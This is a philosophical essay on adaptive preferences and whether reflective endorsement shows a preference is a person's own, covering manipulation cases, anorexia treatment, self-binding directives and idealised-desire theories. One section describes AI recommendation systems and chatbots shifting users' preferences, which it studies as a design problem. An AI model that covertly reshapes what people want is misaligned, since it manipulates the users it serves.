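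Stoljar replies that people who lack autonomy can still have other protections. Coercion would usually damage whatever autonomy they have left, and liberals think it needs a further justification, such as preventing harm. Even if a theory implied that indoctrination had produced Jehovah's Witnesses' beliefs about blood, she argues, nobody would be entitled to force them to change those beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar argued again in 2024 that saying someone lacks autonomy need not be disrespectful.

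She is right that paternalism does not follow automatically, but she accepts that doctors might be justified in forcing a transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness as a last resort to prevent harm. Ms Pindo Mulla's doctors thought they were in that position. If her refusal was protected because it was autonomous, a theory on which it was not autonomous would have removed that protection when she most needed it.

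Mackenzie instead divides autonomy into having opportunities, having the skills to govern oneself, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. An oppressed woman may lack opportunities but have the other two, so nobody can dismiss all her choices. Khader answers that as long as opportunities are part of autonomy, someone can argue that giving a woman new ones makes up for overriding her will. Mackenzie could give self-government priority, but then that would seem to be the core of autonomy, and it would be simpler to call the missing opportunities an injustice rather than a lack of autonomy.

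Khader's own proposal, from 2011, is to define adaptive preferences without mentioning autonomy. A preference is adaptive in her sense if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing.
- The person would not have formed it in conditions that were good for basic flourishing.

Some women in South Asia leave themselves malnourished so that their husbands and sons can eat. Khader describes an elderly Javanese woman who was told as a child that women must discipline themselves because they are superior to men, who cannot control themselves. She could be committed to that ideal and have thought about it carefully. Khader thinks her preference is bad for her but may still be autonomous. An aid worker can try to improve her situation without first deciding that her preference is not autonomous.

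This is the most convincing response to the dilemma, because it separates harm from ownership. It also avoids the flaw in Elster's condition, since the woman who would have wanted to run a household anyway doesn't meet the third condition. However, endorsement no longer helps to identify harmful preferences. That now requires an account of basic flourishing, and Khader deliberately keeps hers minimal and vague so that people from different cultures can accept it. Malnutrition is an easy case for such an account, but the Deferential Wife, who is well fed and content, is much harder. The third condition is also difficult to check, because nobody can observe what the same woman would have wanted if she had grown up in a fairer society.

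### Bargaining with open eyes

Some women who seem to have adapted know what they are giving up. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They told her that these customs limit their education and movement and make them dependent on men. They also said that veiling shows modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Their income depends partly on a shrine whose appeal to visitors depends on the women's visible purity, so an outsider who abolished these customs would also take away some of that income. Khader explains that, for Narayan, such women have "real stakes" in arrangements that restrict them.

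Narayan objects to treating the Pirzadi women as dupes. She would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired, cognitively or emotionally, or has been literally coerced by someone else. She says the women are bargaining with patriarchy, since they cannot give up seclusion and still keep the respect and income that come with it.

Harriet Baber reads Vasanti's decision in the same way. Vasanti may have judged that living in a home where she was beaten was less bad than living on the street without beatings. On this reading, she never preferred abuse and would have taken a better option if she had one. The fox, too, may only be pretending to himself that he doesn't want the grapes.

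Stoljar accepts that such decisions can be rational but denies that this makes them autonomous, since people can calculate well with a gun to their heads. That is fair, but the gun example also suggests that the problem may lie in the threat and not in the preference, since it is sensible for a woman being robbed to prefer her life to her purse.

Not everyone would change their preferences if they had better options. Stoljar cites a magazine report about an American town where a factory closed and many men lost well-paid jobs. In several families the wives became successful breadwinners, yet both spouses still called the husband the head of the household. The women kept this belief even though they had gained some of the power they were raised to leave to men. They may have valued the belief for its own sake, or they may have been protecting their husbands' pride, and we can't tell which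 just from the fact that they had more options.

Endorsement is still informative in these cases if the question is precise enough. Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. She straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and takes care never to seem aggressive, because white colleagues and clients would otherwise think less of her. If asked, she could say that she stands by doing this, because it gets her better cases, but that she doesn't approve of having to do it. Her first answer is a reason not to stop her, and her second is a reason to change the profession. An interviewer who asked about only one of these would conclude either that she was content or that she was a victim who didn't know her own mind.

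Lydia may also come to enjoy what she once did out of necessity. Reform would then take away something she values, and Khader thinks feminists should count this as a loss even if the reform is worth making.

### When outsiders see adaptation

Observers often cannot tell a bargain from an adaptation. *Adaptive Preferences* (by Urna Chakrabarty, Jesse Prinz and seven others, in a 2023 collection, according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog) surveyed ordinary people's opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. This may be good psychology, but people who judge from a description have to guess what the woman thinks, and they know little about what would happen to her if she left. A majority verdict also would not settle what the philosophers disagree about, which is whether her attitude was irrational and whether it was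 her own.

The risk of misreading is especially clear with disability. Many disabled people say that they are happy with their lives and would not choose to be without their disability. Others often explain this as sour grapes. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this explanation assumes what is in dispute, because contentment with disability is a suspicious adaptation only if disability makes a life worse. Disabled people's own reports are some of the best evidence on whether it does, so it is circular to discard them because they are unexpected. Analysts who dismissed contented gay patients as secretly afraid of women made a similar mistake.

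Adapting can even restore a person's autonomy. In his chapter for Veltman and Piper, Christman compares two women after serious accidents. Abby changes her values to suit her new circumstances and finds her life worth pursuing. Bernice uses her wheelchair every day but hates it, and can see her choices only as expressions of the accident. Christman thinks Abby has kept her autonomy and Bernice has largely lost hers. The judgement about Bernice seems harsh, since her anger may be as much her own as Abby's acceptance. But he is surely right about Abby, because if adapting to fewer options always cast doubt on a preference, she would have been more autonomous had she stayed miserable.

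The Deferential Wife could also try to use Barnes's argument, since she is content and outsiders assume that her life is worse than she thinks. The argument gives her a claim to be taken seriously, but how much her report shows about the alternatives depends on what she has been able to compare. Someone who became disabled at thirty has lived with and without a disability, whereas the wife has hardly formed an interest of her own and so has little idea what it would be like to pursue one.

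## Does it matter how and when the endorsement arose?

The Deferential Wife learned her standards slowly, from many people who probably believed in them, so it is hard to say which of those influences were unfair. Philosophers simplify the problem by imagining someone who changes another person's values overnight.

In a 1995 story by Alfred Mele, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works almost all the time and loves it. Beth has thought carefully about how she wants to live, and keeps plenty of time for other things. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he fails to persuade her, he secretly hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values and remove any that would compete with them. Beth now wants to work all day too, and when she reflects on this, she approves.

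Beth, like the addict hypnotised into enjoying his craving, passes any test based only on present endorsement. Most people feel that Ann's devotion to work is her own and that Beth's is not, but nothing in the two women's present states of mind explains the difference.

### Why Beth can't detect the change

David Shoemaker suggests that implanted attitudes are not a person's own because the person cannot examine or change them. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) replies that brainwashers need not damage their victim's ability to reflect. They can instead make the new values so central to her that she judges everything else by them. If Beth wonders whether to take up tennis again, she will ask how it would affect her work. She can reflect just as well as Ann, but she does so by standards the dean chose.

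Frankfurt would hold Ann and Beth equally responsible for what they do. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits with the rest of their mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar view using a version of the story in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if this Beth maliciously injured someone, it would be reasonable to blame her, because she would really bear her victim ill will, even though the manipulators had caused it.

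Talbert may be right about blame, but that doesn't show that Beth governs herself. A victim who resents Beth is reacting to how she treats him now, whereas her autonomy depends on who controls her life, and the dean has taken control of a large part of it. If the dean had not reduced her autonomy, it would be hard to say what he had taken from her, since she enjoys her new life as much as the old one.

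People sometimes react to something in these stories other than the manipulation. In the examples Mele now prefers, an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Readers may deny that the new values are hers partly because the values are bad, as participants did in the experiments on the true self. Mele also describes Phil, a generous man who has long believed, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly give him the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would refuse him credit for it. But Phil was already generous, and the surgeons changed only what he thinks he deserves. The story of Ann and Beth is a fairer test because working long hours is neither especially good nor especially bad.

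### Three conditions on a preference's history

If present endorsement is not enough, a theory of autonomy needs a further condition. John Christman, Ben Colburn and Mele have each proposed one.

Christman at first held that a preference is autonomous only if the person had approved of how it developed, or would have if they had considered it. As Weimer explains, Christman later replaced this with a hypothetical test, under which a preference is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained critical reflection on how it formed. A man who learns that he supports his football team only because his father took him to matches will probably not mind, so his loyalty passes the test.

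Beth might be horrified to learn what the dean did. But she might also be grateful, because by her new standards he stopped her from wasting her evenings. Weimer objects that Beth's present psychology determines how she would react, so sufficiently thorough brainwashers could make sure that she passed the test. Christman could add Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence. Beth would then fail the test, but only because of what the brainwashers did to her, regardless of how she feels about it.

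Colburn's condition is that the influence must not depend on being hidden. It works well for an advertisement that makes people want a drink only if they don't notice it, and for the fox, who could hardly keep despising the grapes if he admitted why he started. It works less well for Beth, because the dean's method may not have needed secrecy, even though he kept his plan secret. If he had strapped her to a chair and explained every step, she might have ended up with the same values. Taken literally, the condition rules out deceiving people into a preference but not openly forcing one on them.

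Mele's condition concerns people's capacities for controlling their own minds, such as the ability to assess and revise their values. In the version Weimer discusses, people do not hold a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities and, as a result, they are practically unable to give it up. "Practically unable" means they cannot bring about the conditions in which they would lose the value, and those conditions will not arise otherwise. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities and left her practically unable to give up her new devotion to work, so it is not autonomous, however grateful she is.

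Mele's 2025 version is about moral responsibility and has four parts. A person is not responsible for an action if:

1. For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. They were responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which they did not consent, suddenly and radically changed their values so that the action appealed to them.
4. Because of the manipulation, they either could not bring themselves to do otherwise or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators had implanted.

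The condition is negative, in that it excludes people with a certain kind of past but does not require anyone to have a past. Mele words it this way to allow for Athena, an imaginary woman created by magic as an adult, with a full set of values and the power to drop any of them. He isn't sure that such a being is possible, but if she is, she might be responsible for her first action. If a negative condition is also right for autonomy, people do not have to show that their values have a respectable history, and anyone who doubts that a value is a person's own has to say what went wrong in how it arose.

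### Does the same reasoning condemn parents?

Parents also shape people without their consent. A mother may use praise and disapproval to teach her son to be honest long before he can judge whether honesty is worth caring about. By thirty, he may be unable to tell even a convenient lie.

The son passes Christman's test if he learns how he came to be honest and is glad of it. But a woman brought up to obey her husband would probably pass too, and so would Benson's student.

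Colburn's condition does better here than it did with Beth, because it distinguishes between kinds of upbringing. The mother can tell her son what she did and why, and he will probably stay honest. Suppose instead that a father keeps telling his daughter she is a brilliant violinist when she is only competent. Her devotion to the violin depends on his lie if she would quit on learning the truth, but no longer depends on it if she finds out and keeps playing. But parents who openly teach a girl obedience because they believe in it also meet the condition.

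Mele's condition doesn't rule out the son's honesty, even though he had no say in acquiring it and now can't give it up. A toddler has few capacities for anyone to bypass, and the 2025 version applies only to people who already had settled values. This clears the mother, but it also clears some terrible parents. Talbert recounts Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose father is a vicious dictator and who grows up unable to see that his own cruelty is wrong. JoJo never had better values for his father to overturn. Wolf excuses him because he can't recognise moral reasons, not directly because of his history.

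Adults also pick up attitudes without assessing them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that many everyday influences may bypass the same capacities, and that theorists who appeal to bypassing need not claim that it always removes responsibility. Someone who buys a brand of tea because of a tune in an advertisement can easily switch brands. For Mele, Beth differs from the tea drinker because she cannot give up the value.

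These conditions are therefore most useful when a person had a point of view before the influence began, as Beth did before the dean overrode hers. If someone's upbringing gave them their only point of view, it overrode no earlier judgement, so a critic needs some other standard, such as whether the child learned to question what the parents taught.

A desire that began autonomously can also stop being autonomous. Weimer describes another of Mele's characters, Alice, an addiction specialist who freely chooses to become a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but finds that she can't get rid of the craving. Mele concluded that autonomy over a desire depends on what the person can do about it now as well as on how it began.

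### Gratitude after compulsory treatment

Alice approved of her desire first and rejected it later. Patients treated against their will sometimes do the reverse, resisting the treatment at first and later being glad of it. Doctors and families may take this as proof that they were right to interfere.

For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 with current or recent anorexia. Only two had ever been under a formal treatment order, but 15 described losing some freedom of choice, for instance because staff threatened to detain them or their parents consented for them. All 29 thought it right to override a refusal if that was necessary to save the patient's life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were grateful for it in hindsight. One was sure that she would have starved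 to death without it, and hated to think that "just because I said 'no' I would have been left".

Such complete agreement is striking, especially since eight of the women were still inpatients and one had declined treatment after a bad experience in hospital. But the researchers recruited through treatment centres, so they were unlikely to meet people who had broken off all contact with services, and they could not interview anyone who had died. They also asked mostly about what should happen to people with anorexia in general, and a woman can support a rule while believing that her own doctors applied it badly.

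A deeper problem is that treatment may change the person who later judges it. Beth would also thank the dean. If later gratitude were enough to justify an interference, the most thorough manipulation would be the easiest to justify, because the manipulator could produce the gratitude too.

The problem also arises without brainwashing. Suppose parents force their daughter to study medicine when she wants to study music. At forty she loves being a doctor and thanks them. If they had let her study music, she might have been just as thankful that they had not interfered. Her approval can't show that they chose correctly if she would have approved of either choice. Similarly, a patient whose doctors leave her alone may become more attached to her illness and be glad they didn't intervene.

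The interviews do contain evidence that treatment had not simply taught these women to approve of it. The women supported compulsion to save life, but most thought that forcing treatment on someone not in danger would not lead to real recovery, and many thought it could do harm. They also criticised their own care. Some resented staff or parents who had belittled, ignored or punished them, while others had accepted strict limits from people they trusted and did not regard this as coercion. Tan and colleagues conclude that these relationships mattered more to the women than how much freedom they had lost. So a patient's gratitude may partly reflect how people treated her, and it does not support compulsion by someone who would have treated her with contempt.

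Gratitude is also better evidence when the patient explains it by something she already cared about. Suppose a woman complained at the worst point of her illness that she had lost her friends because of it, and is now glad to be alive because she has them back. The treatment did not create the standard by which she approves of it. Her gratitude is weaker evidence if all she can say is that she now sees things as her doctors do.

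A doctor who has to decide now can only predict that the patient will later be grateful, and may be wrong. Patricia had been force-fed six times and still called it torture.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

A person can also approve of an interference before it happens. *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*, from King's College London, explains that people with a mental illness can use these directives while well to request that doctors admit and treat them against their will if they become unwell. Some writers call the documents Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without going to them. Because the approval comes first, the requested treatment cannot have produced it.

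Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, found 50 articles that discussed reasons for and against such directives. Until recently, very little of this literature reported what patients thought. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, used a survey of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, which involves episodes of mania and depression. Seventy-seven per cent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

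The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 of these people gave. Of the 463 who were in favour, 89% said their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not at other times. Another had already given staff permission to detain them, and explained, "It gives back the power to me."

These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder as a whole. A charity sent the survey to about 20,000 people on its mailing list, and fewer than 6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. The question began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It also asked whether doctors should respect a person's whole care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it, and the plan might ask for something other than compulsory treatment. But 36% of those who explained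 their support had experienced detention, compared with 25% of those who explained their opposition, so support did not come only from people unfamiliar with it.

Of the 65 people who explained why they were against self-binding, 26 thought that what they wanted when unwell could still be valid. One said that mania made them happy and productive and moved their life on in important ways. This person agreed that their depression was destructive, but feared that a psychiatrist would press them to sign up to treatment for mania as well. They approved of their mania even when they were well, so a doctor would have no earlier objection to enforce. People who had doubts also worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

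An earlier endorsement does not automatically outrank a later one. A devout man might sign a statement telling his family to ignore him if he ever says he has lost his faith. If he later thinks it over and becomes an atheist, his family should not make him go to church, because he is as able to decide now as he was when he signed.

Most people in the survey seemed to assume that doctors would use a directive only after the person had lost the ability to decide about treatment. Used that way, a directive guides doctors on which of the person's judgements to follow when the person can't make a new one, and it doesn't conflict with another competent judgement. But people write these directives to get help early in an episode, before it has done much damage, when they may still be able to decide. Gergel and colleagues report that this worry has done much to keep self-binding out of law and practice,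 although very few of the people surveyed raised it.

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea of impaired capacity and wants governments to abolish involuntary treatment, but it also supports the right to plan in advance. These positions conflict when someone plans in advance to be treated against their will. The survey shows that many people with experience of severe illness would regard an absolute ban as overriding their wishes. It does not prove that the Committee is wrong about involuntary treatment, since those who objected to self-binding also have rights.

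Self-binding directives suit bipolar disorder because episodes end and people usually regain the ability to decide. Many have been well and ill several times and can compare the two. A woman who has had anorexia since she was ten has had no healthy period as an adult in which to write a directive.

### When endorsement changes with a switch

Doctors can sometimes compare two states of the same person within a short time. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, most often to treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Researchers are also testing it for psychiatric disorders, including anorexia. The stimulation changes personality in a small number of patients. Staff can switch the device off, so they can ask these patients about the change both with and without stimulation.

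Pugh and colleagues describe a 70-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who developed intense sexual urges after the operation and insisted that his partner satisfy them. Afterwards he would return to his normal self and realise that he had urges he neither wanted nor could control. The device had given him a desire he rejected, but his values had not changed, so he could still judge whether the relief from his Parkinson's symptoms was worth this side effect.

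Other patients become apathetic about things that used to matter to them. If such a patient says he is happy to continue treatment, he may mean only that he no longer cares what it has done to him. Pugh and colleagues think doctors should give this preference much less weight, particularly if he says something different when the device is off. They take the same view of a patient who develops new sexual urges and, unlike the 70-year-old, welcomes them. In both cases, the treatment may have changed the values on which the patient bases the endorsement.

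Untreated illness may affect a patient's judgement as much as the device does, so the judgement made with the device off should not always be believed over the one made with it on. Someone receiving stimulation for depression might think life worthless with the device off and be amazed by that opinion with it on. When the two judgements conflict, the patient and the doctors need some way to choose between them.

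Pugh and colleagues use the same test here as for anorexia, asking whether the change makes sense to the person given their long-held values. They illustrate it with Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who becomes generous overnight after ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised. This changes him only because he already dislikes the idea of dying that way, so his generosity, though sudden, is authentically his. Pugh and colleagues compare the process to rebuilding a raft at sea, where sailors can replace any plank but must stand on the others while they do it.

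Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill disagree that authenticity depends on the past. They point out that if a woman has had obsessive-compulsive disorder for many years, continuing to have obsessions might suit her life story, but her real self might be better off without them. Pugh and colleagues can accept this example, because the woman may have hated her obsessions the whole time. Losing them would then fit her values, even though it would break with her habits.

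Their test also gives a plausible verdict on Beth. Her values fit together perfectly after the brainwashing, but nothing she cared about before gave her a reason to adopt them, and the brainwashers removed whatever would have counted against them. In this respect the test achieves what Christman wanted without relying on how she feels when she learns of the brainwashing.

However, requiring existing values to play a part in the change may exclude changes that people rightly regard as their own. A man with no interest in children may become a father by accident and find that his daughter matters more to him than anything else. Perhaps some earlier value explains this, but with enough searching one can probably find such a value for almost any change. The test can also be too lenient. A cult recruiter who knows that a student is lonely and idealistic can appeal to both traits, so that each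 step makes sense to the student. Even Scrooge's ghosts chose what to show him and frightened him with his own grave. Pugh and colleagues are right that existing values should play a part, but it also matters whether the person had a fair chance to consider the other side.

### AI systems and gradual change

Recommendation systems and chatbots can influence what people want without anyone planning a particular result. Some writers on AI judge such a change by how far the person directed it, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. This test adds to the conditions on history by considering people's control during the change, when they can still object by their old standards. It does not give a clear verdict in every case. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions a casual listener whom YouTube recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The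 listener could have closed the page at any time, but may never have noticed there was a decision to make.

Kanwal and Tran build reflective endorsement into a mathematical model of how an AI system may affect a person. They require that the person's dissatisfaction with what happened over some period, judged by their preferences at the end of it, not exceed a limit set by the designers. A system could meet this requirement by changing the person's preferences, just as the dean made Beth grateful. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast the system may move those preferences, compared with what would have happened otherwise or, in education, with what a human tutor would have done. Mele's 2025 condition covers only sudden and radical changes, whereas these limits also cover small changes that add up. But a limit on the amount of change treats helping a smoker to quit much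 like persuading a non-smoker to start. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that leaving people alone is the wrong standard of comparison when their preferences already involve addiction or violence, and that designers still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

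## Would a fully informed and coherent person give up every harmful preference?

After the brainwashing, Beth can judge her new life only by the values the dean chose for her. Other people reflect while they are frightened, exhausted or mistaken about the facts. An obvious remedy is to ask what a person would endorse if fully informed, coherent and clear-headed, whether or not they endorse it now. This is called idealised endorsement. Anna, the dancer who refuses surgery on her leg, might accept the surgery if she vividly pictured never dancing again.

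The philosophers who developed this idea mostly wanted to explain what is good or valuable, not which desires are a person's own. Their theories therefore give a new reason to hope that reflection could detect harmful preferences. If everyone would give up their harmful preferences once they knew enough and thought clearly, any preference that survived would be harmless.

### Three ways to idealise a person

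Richard Brandt's version, from 1979, relies on what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire. A smoker might picture his father's last months with emphysema every time he reaches for a cigarette. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a desire counts as rational on this view if the person would still have it after taking in every relevant fact they could obtain, in "an ideally vivid way". A person's good then consists in getting what they rationally desire.

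Brandt's procedure uses only facts and logic. He excluded praise, rewards, appeals to authority and evaluative language because he wanted a test that did not presuppose any values. The person's psychology stays as it is except where the facts change it, and the result is whichever desires remain. A woman who has feared dogs since one bit her in childhood might lose the fear by often recalling how few dogs bite. If so, her fear is irrational by Brandt's definition.

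In 1986, Peter Railton asked what advice the idealised person would give. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error, but has the same basic motives. This adviser would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what the adviser would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, because a fully informed person may need different things from an ignorant one. Someone who already knows what is wrong with him doesn't need a diagnosis, but he would want his ignorant self to see a doctor.

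David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict can crave a drug without valuing it. On his theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A man thinking of becoming a hermit would have to imagine the silent evenings as well as know that there would be many of them. The theory idealises how fully people imagine something but holds their underlying dispositions fixed. Lewis allowed that these dispositions might differ between people, in which case there might be no single answer about what is a value for all of "us".

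### What information can change

None of these theories guarantees that a harmful desire will disappear. The smoker could picture emphysema repeatedly and still want his cigarette as much as ever. Brandt accepted this consequence and did not call such a desire irrational, because the facts had already influenced it as much as they could.

It therefore matters why a desire survives the test. If any reason will do, a craving can pass because habit has made it unresponsive to information. The result is more reassuring if the desire has to survive because the informed person sees that it is worth having. But then some desires must be worth having before anyone applies the test, so passing it doesn't explain what makes them worth having.

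Railton has a better answer about the smoker. The adviser can feel the craving and still want the smoker to quit, for the sake of his lungs and his children. But this advice relies on the smoker's other existing concerns. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a similar point about Brandt's moral theory, in which people who have undergone cognitive psychotherapy choose what kind of society to live in. It argues that whether they would choose a utilitarian society depends mainly on whether they were already benevolent, not on the therapy. Facts can show people how to pursue what they care about, but it is much less clear that they can make people care about something new.

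Vivid information can also remove harmless desires. A woman who kept picturing what was happening inside her friends' stomachs might stop enjoying dinner with them, but that would not mean she had been wrong to enjoy it.

### Could anyone take in all the facts?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may be impossible to hold in one mind. To know how good a life would be, a person needs to know what living it is like, and some experiences depend on ignorance. Members of a closed religious community grow up not knowing what other lives offer, so someone who remembers many other lives cannot experience this one as they do. She might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that she could then compare the lives fairly, since she would have judged each by different standards while living it. He also worried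 that a fully informed adviser might see a return to ordinary ignorance as most people see severe brain damage, and wish her ordinary self dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's character limits which lives she can appreciate from the inside. Appreciating a cautious person's life takes caution and appreciating a reckless person's life takes recklessness, but nobody can fully have both traits at once. Someone whose character had changed enough to take in every possible life would also be very unlike the person she was supposed to advise, so it is hard to see why her preferences should have authority over that person.

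Defenders can reply that nobody needs to know everything. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration, and the smoker's adviser needs to know about lungs. This reply works well for decisions that depend on a few facts. It works less well for the Deferential Wife, because she most needs to know what it would be like to have interests of her own, and she could learn this only by becoming someone who had them.

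The reply also requires someone to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that this choice can bring in the values at issue. The same facts about smoking can be presented as a table of death rates, a photograph of a diseased lung or a memory of the first cigarette after dinner. All three are accurate, but they may leave the smoker with different desires. If Brandt calls the photograph the ideally vivid presentation because it makes people quit, he has assumed that they ought to quit.

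Conditions such as being sober, rested and calm are easier to defend. People remember better and make fewer mistakes in that state, and anyone can confirm this without taking a view on smoking. A judgement made then therefore deserves more trust than one made in a panic. But a contented smoker can easily meet these conditions and still want to smoke.

### Gibbard's coherent anorexic

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard imagined a woman with anorexia who is fully informed and coherent but still prefers to starve. She knows all the facts, including that she will die, and pictures them vividly. She makes no error of logic, and her preferences fit together.

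Her preference passes Brandt's test because she still has it after learning the facts. A Railton-style adviser who shared her basic motives would want her to starve. Lewis could say that she is not one of "us", so her disposition does not affect what we value, but then she cannot use his theory to judge her own case.

Requiring more coherence wouldn't help either. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) compares reasoning to solving a set of simultaneous equations. People whose projects conflict can change their projects or their circumstances, whereas they can't change the world to fit conflicting evidence. A woman can therefore satisfy a requirement for more coherence by giving up the wish to live, as Gibbard's woman already has, and she can pass Pugh's test of coherence the same way.

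Gibbard used the case to support his theory of what it means to call something rational. On his view, to call a choice rational is to express that one accepts norms that permit it. People who accept norms against starving can therefore call her irrational without finding a mistake of fact or logic. The theory explains how they can disagree with her, but it does not identify anything in her own outlook that should change her mind.

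Railton could answer that the human mind does not work like this, and that any actual woman who knew so much would want to live. The clinical evidence of ambivalence gives him some support. But if that is the whole answer, starving is bad for people only because of the motives they happen to have, and it would not be bad for someone with different motives. Philosophers disagree about whether that is acceptable.

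### Street accepts the conclusion

In a 2009 paper, Sharon Street defended such imaginary people, whom she called ideally coherent eccentrics. She thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. On this view, if the coherent anorexic exists and has no value that counts against starving, she has reason to starve.

Street makes this easier to accept by asking what such a person would have to be like. Her main example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought plainly irrational. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street replies that this description leaves out too much. The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked an agonising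 operation for that day. He would then be incoherent over time, since on every other day he would be plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. Alternatively, he might not mind the agony even while he has it. He would then be consistent, but so unlike anyone people have met that their sense that he must be making a mistake is a poor guide.

People who hear about the coherent anorexic are also likely to think of real patients, who are often terrified, wrong about their bodies or privately longing to recover. Because those patients are often making a mistake, people conclude that she must be too. But an anorexic with no inner conflict, who never grieved at losing her friends or spent an evening wishing she could eat, would bear little resemblance to anyone a doctor is likely to meet.

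This is a good reason not to treat Gibbard's example as a description of patients. The theoretical problem remains, because Street still has to say that the imaginary woman's choice is not wrong by any standard that applies to her. Other people may want to save her, and they have their own reasons to try. But Street has to assume that no reason exists independently of what someone values, and anyone who finds it obvious that the woman has a reason to live will reject that assumption.

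### The realist's answer

A realist about value holds that some things matter whether or not anyone cares about them. On this view, the coherent anorexic is mistaken about what matters, however much she reflects. The realist holds that her life is worth more than her thinness, just as agony is as bad on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday.

In *Normativity*, Parfit objects that on the philosopher R. M. Hare's view, nothing can truly be described as mattering, and the only truth is that people care about some things. If that were right, the dispute with the coherent anorexic would only be a clash between what she cares about and what others care about. Parfit thinks that people who tell her that her life matters mean more than this.

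Realists can give the verdict that most people want without claiming that she has overlooked a fact about calories or death. But they must assume that there are truths about what matters and that people can come to know them, and they must explain why she cannot see this one when she sees everything else. People have no instrument for detecting value, so in practice they will judge whether a realist is right by thinking about it. Realists can therefore still use reflection as evidence of what is good, as long as they don't treat it as what makes things good.

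### Korsgaard's account of reflection

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, thinks realists stop justifying moral obligations too early. She argues that people believe in values that exist independently of them only because they are already confident that morality's demands are justified. Someone who has lost that confidence and asks why they should do something hard learns nothing from being told that the obligation simply exists. Korsgaard tries to show that reflection itself commits every person to valuing humanity.

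Korsgaard distinguishes her use of reflective endorsement from an older one. David Hume, as Korsgaard reads him, asked whether human beings are better off for having moral feelings, and concluded that they are. But a feeling that is useful in general can be pointless on a given occasion. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who disapproves of injustice because it usually does harm, and who has the chance to commit an unjust act that is secret and useful in every way. If the lawyer decides that her disapproval is no reason to hold back, she can also ask why usefulness is a reason to go ahead. Korsgaard therefore follows Kant in applying the test to each motive as it arises, and says that the test used in this way is "morality itself".

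Korsgaard's argument starts from the idea that a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act, whereas an animal is simply moved by its desires. Someone who asks this cannot act until they have an answer. Korsgaard says the word "reason" refers to "reflective success", so a desire gives someone a reason to act if they endorse it on reflection.

This seems to invite the regress that troubled Frankfurt, because the person needs a principle for deciding which desires to endorse, and then a reason to adopt that principle. Korsgaard replies that a free will needs some law, but that nothing outside the will can impose one. The only requirement left is Kant's categorical imperative, that whatever principle the person acts on should be fit to serve as a law. Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to show what makes a principle fit. A man may keep his own weapon because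 he wants it, and he may refuse to return a friend's weapon because the friend has gone mad and might hurt someone. But he may not refuse to return it because he wants it for himself. The action and the purpose are each acceptable in the other cases, so the fault must lie in how this principle combines them.

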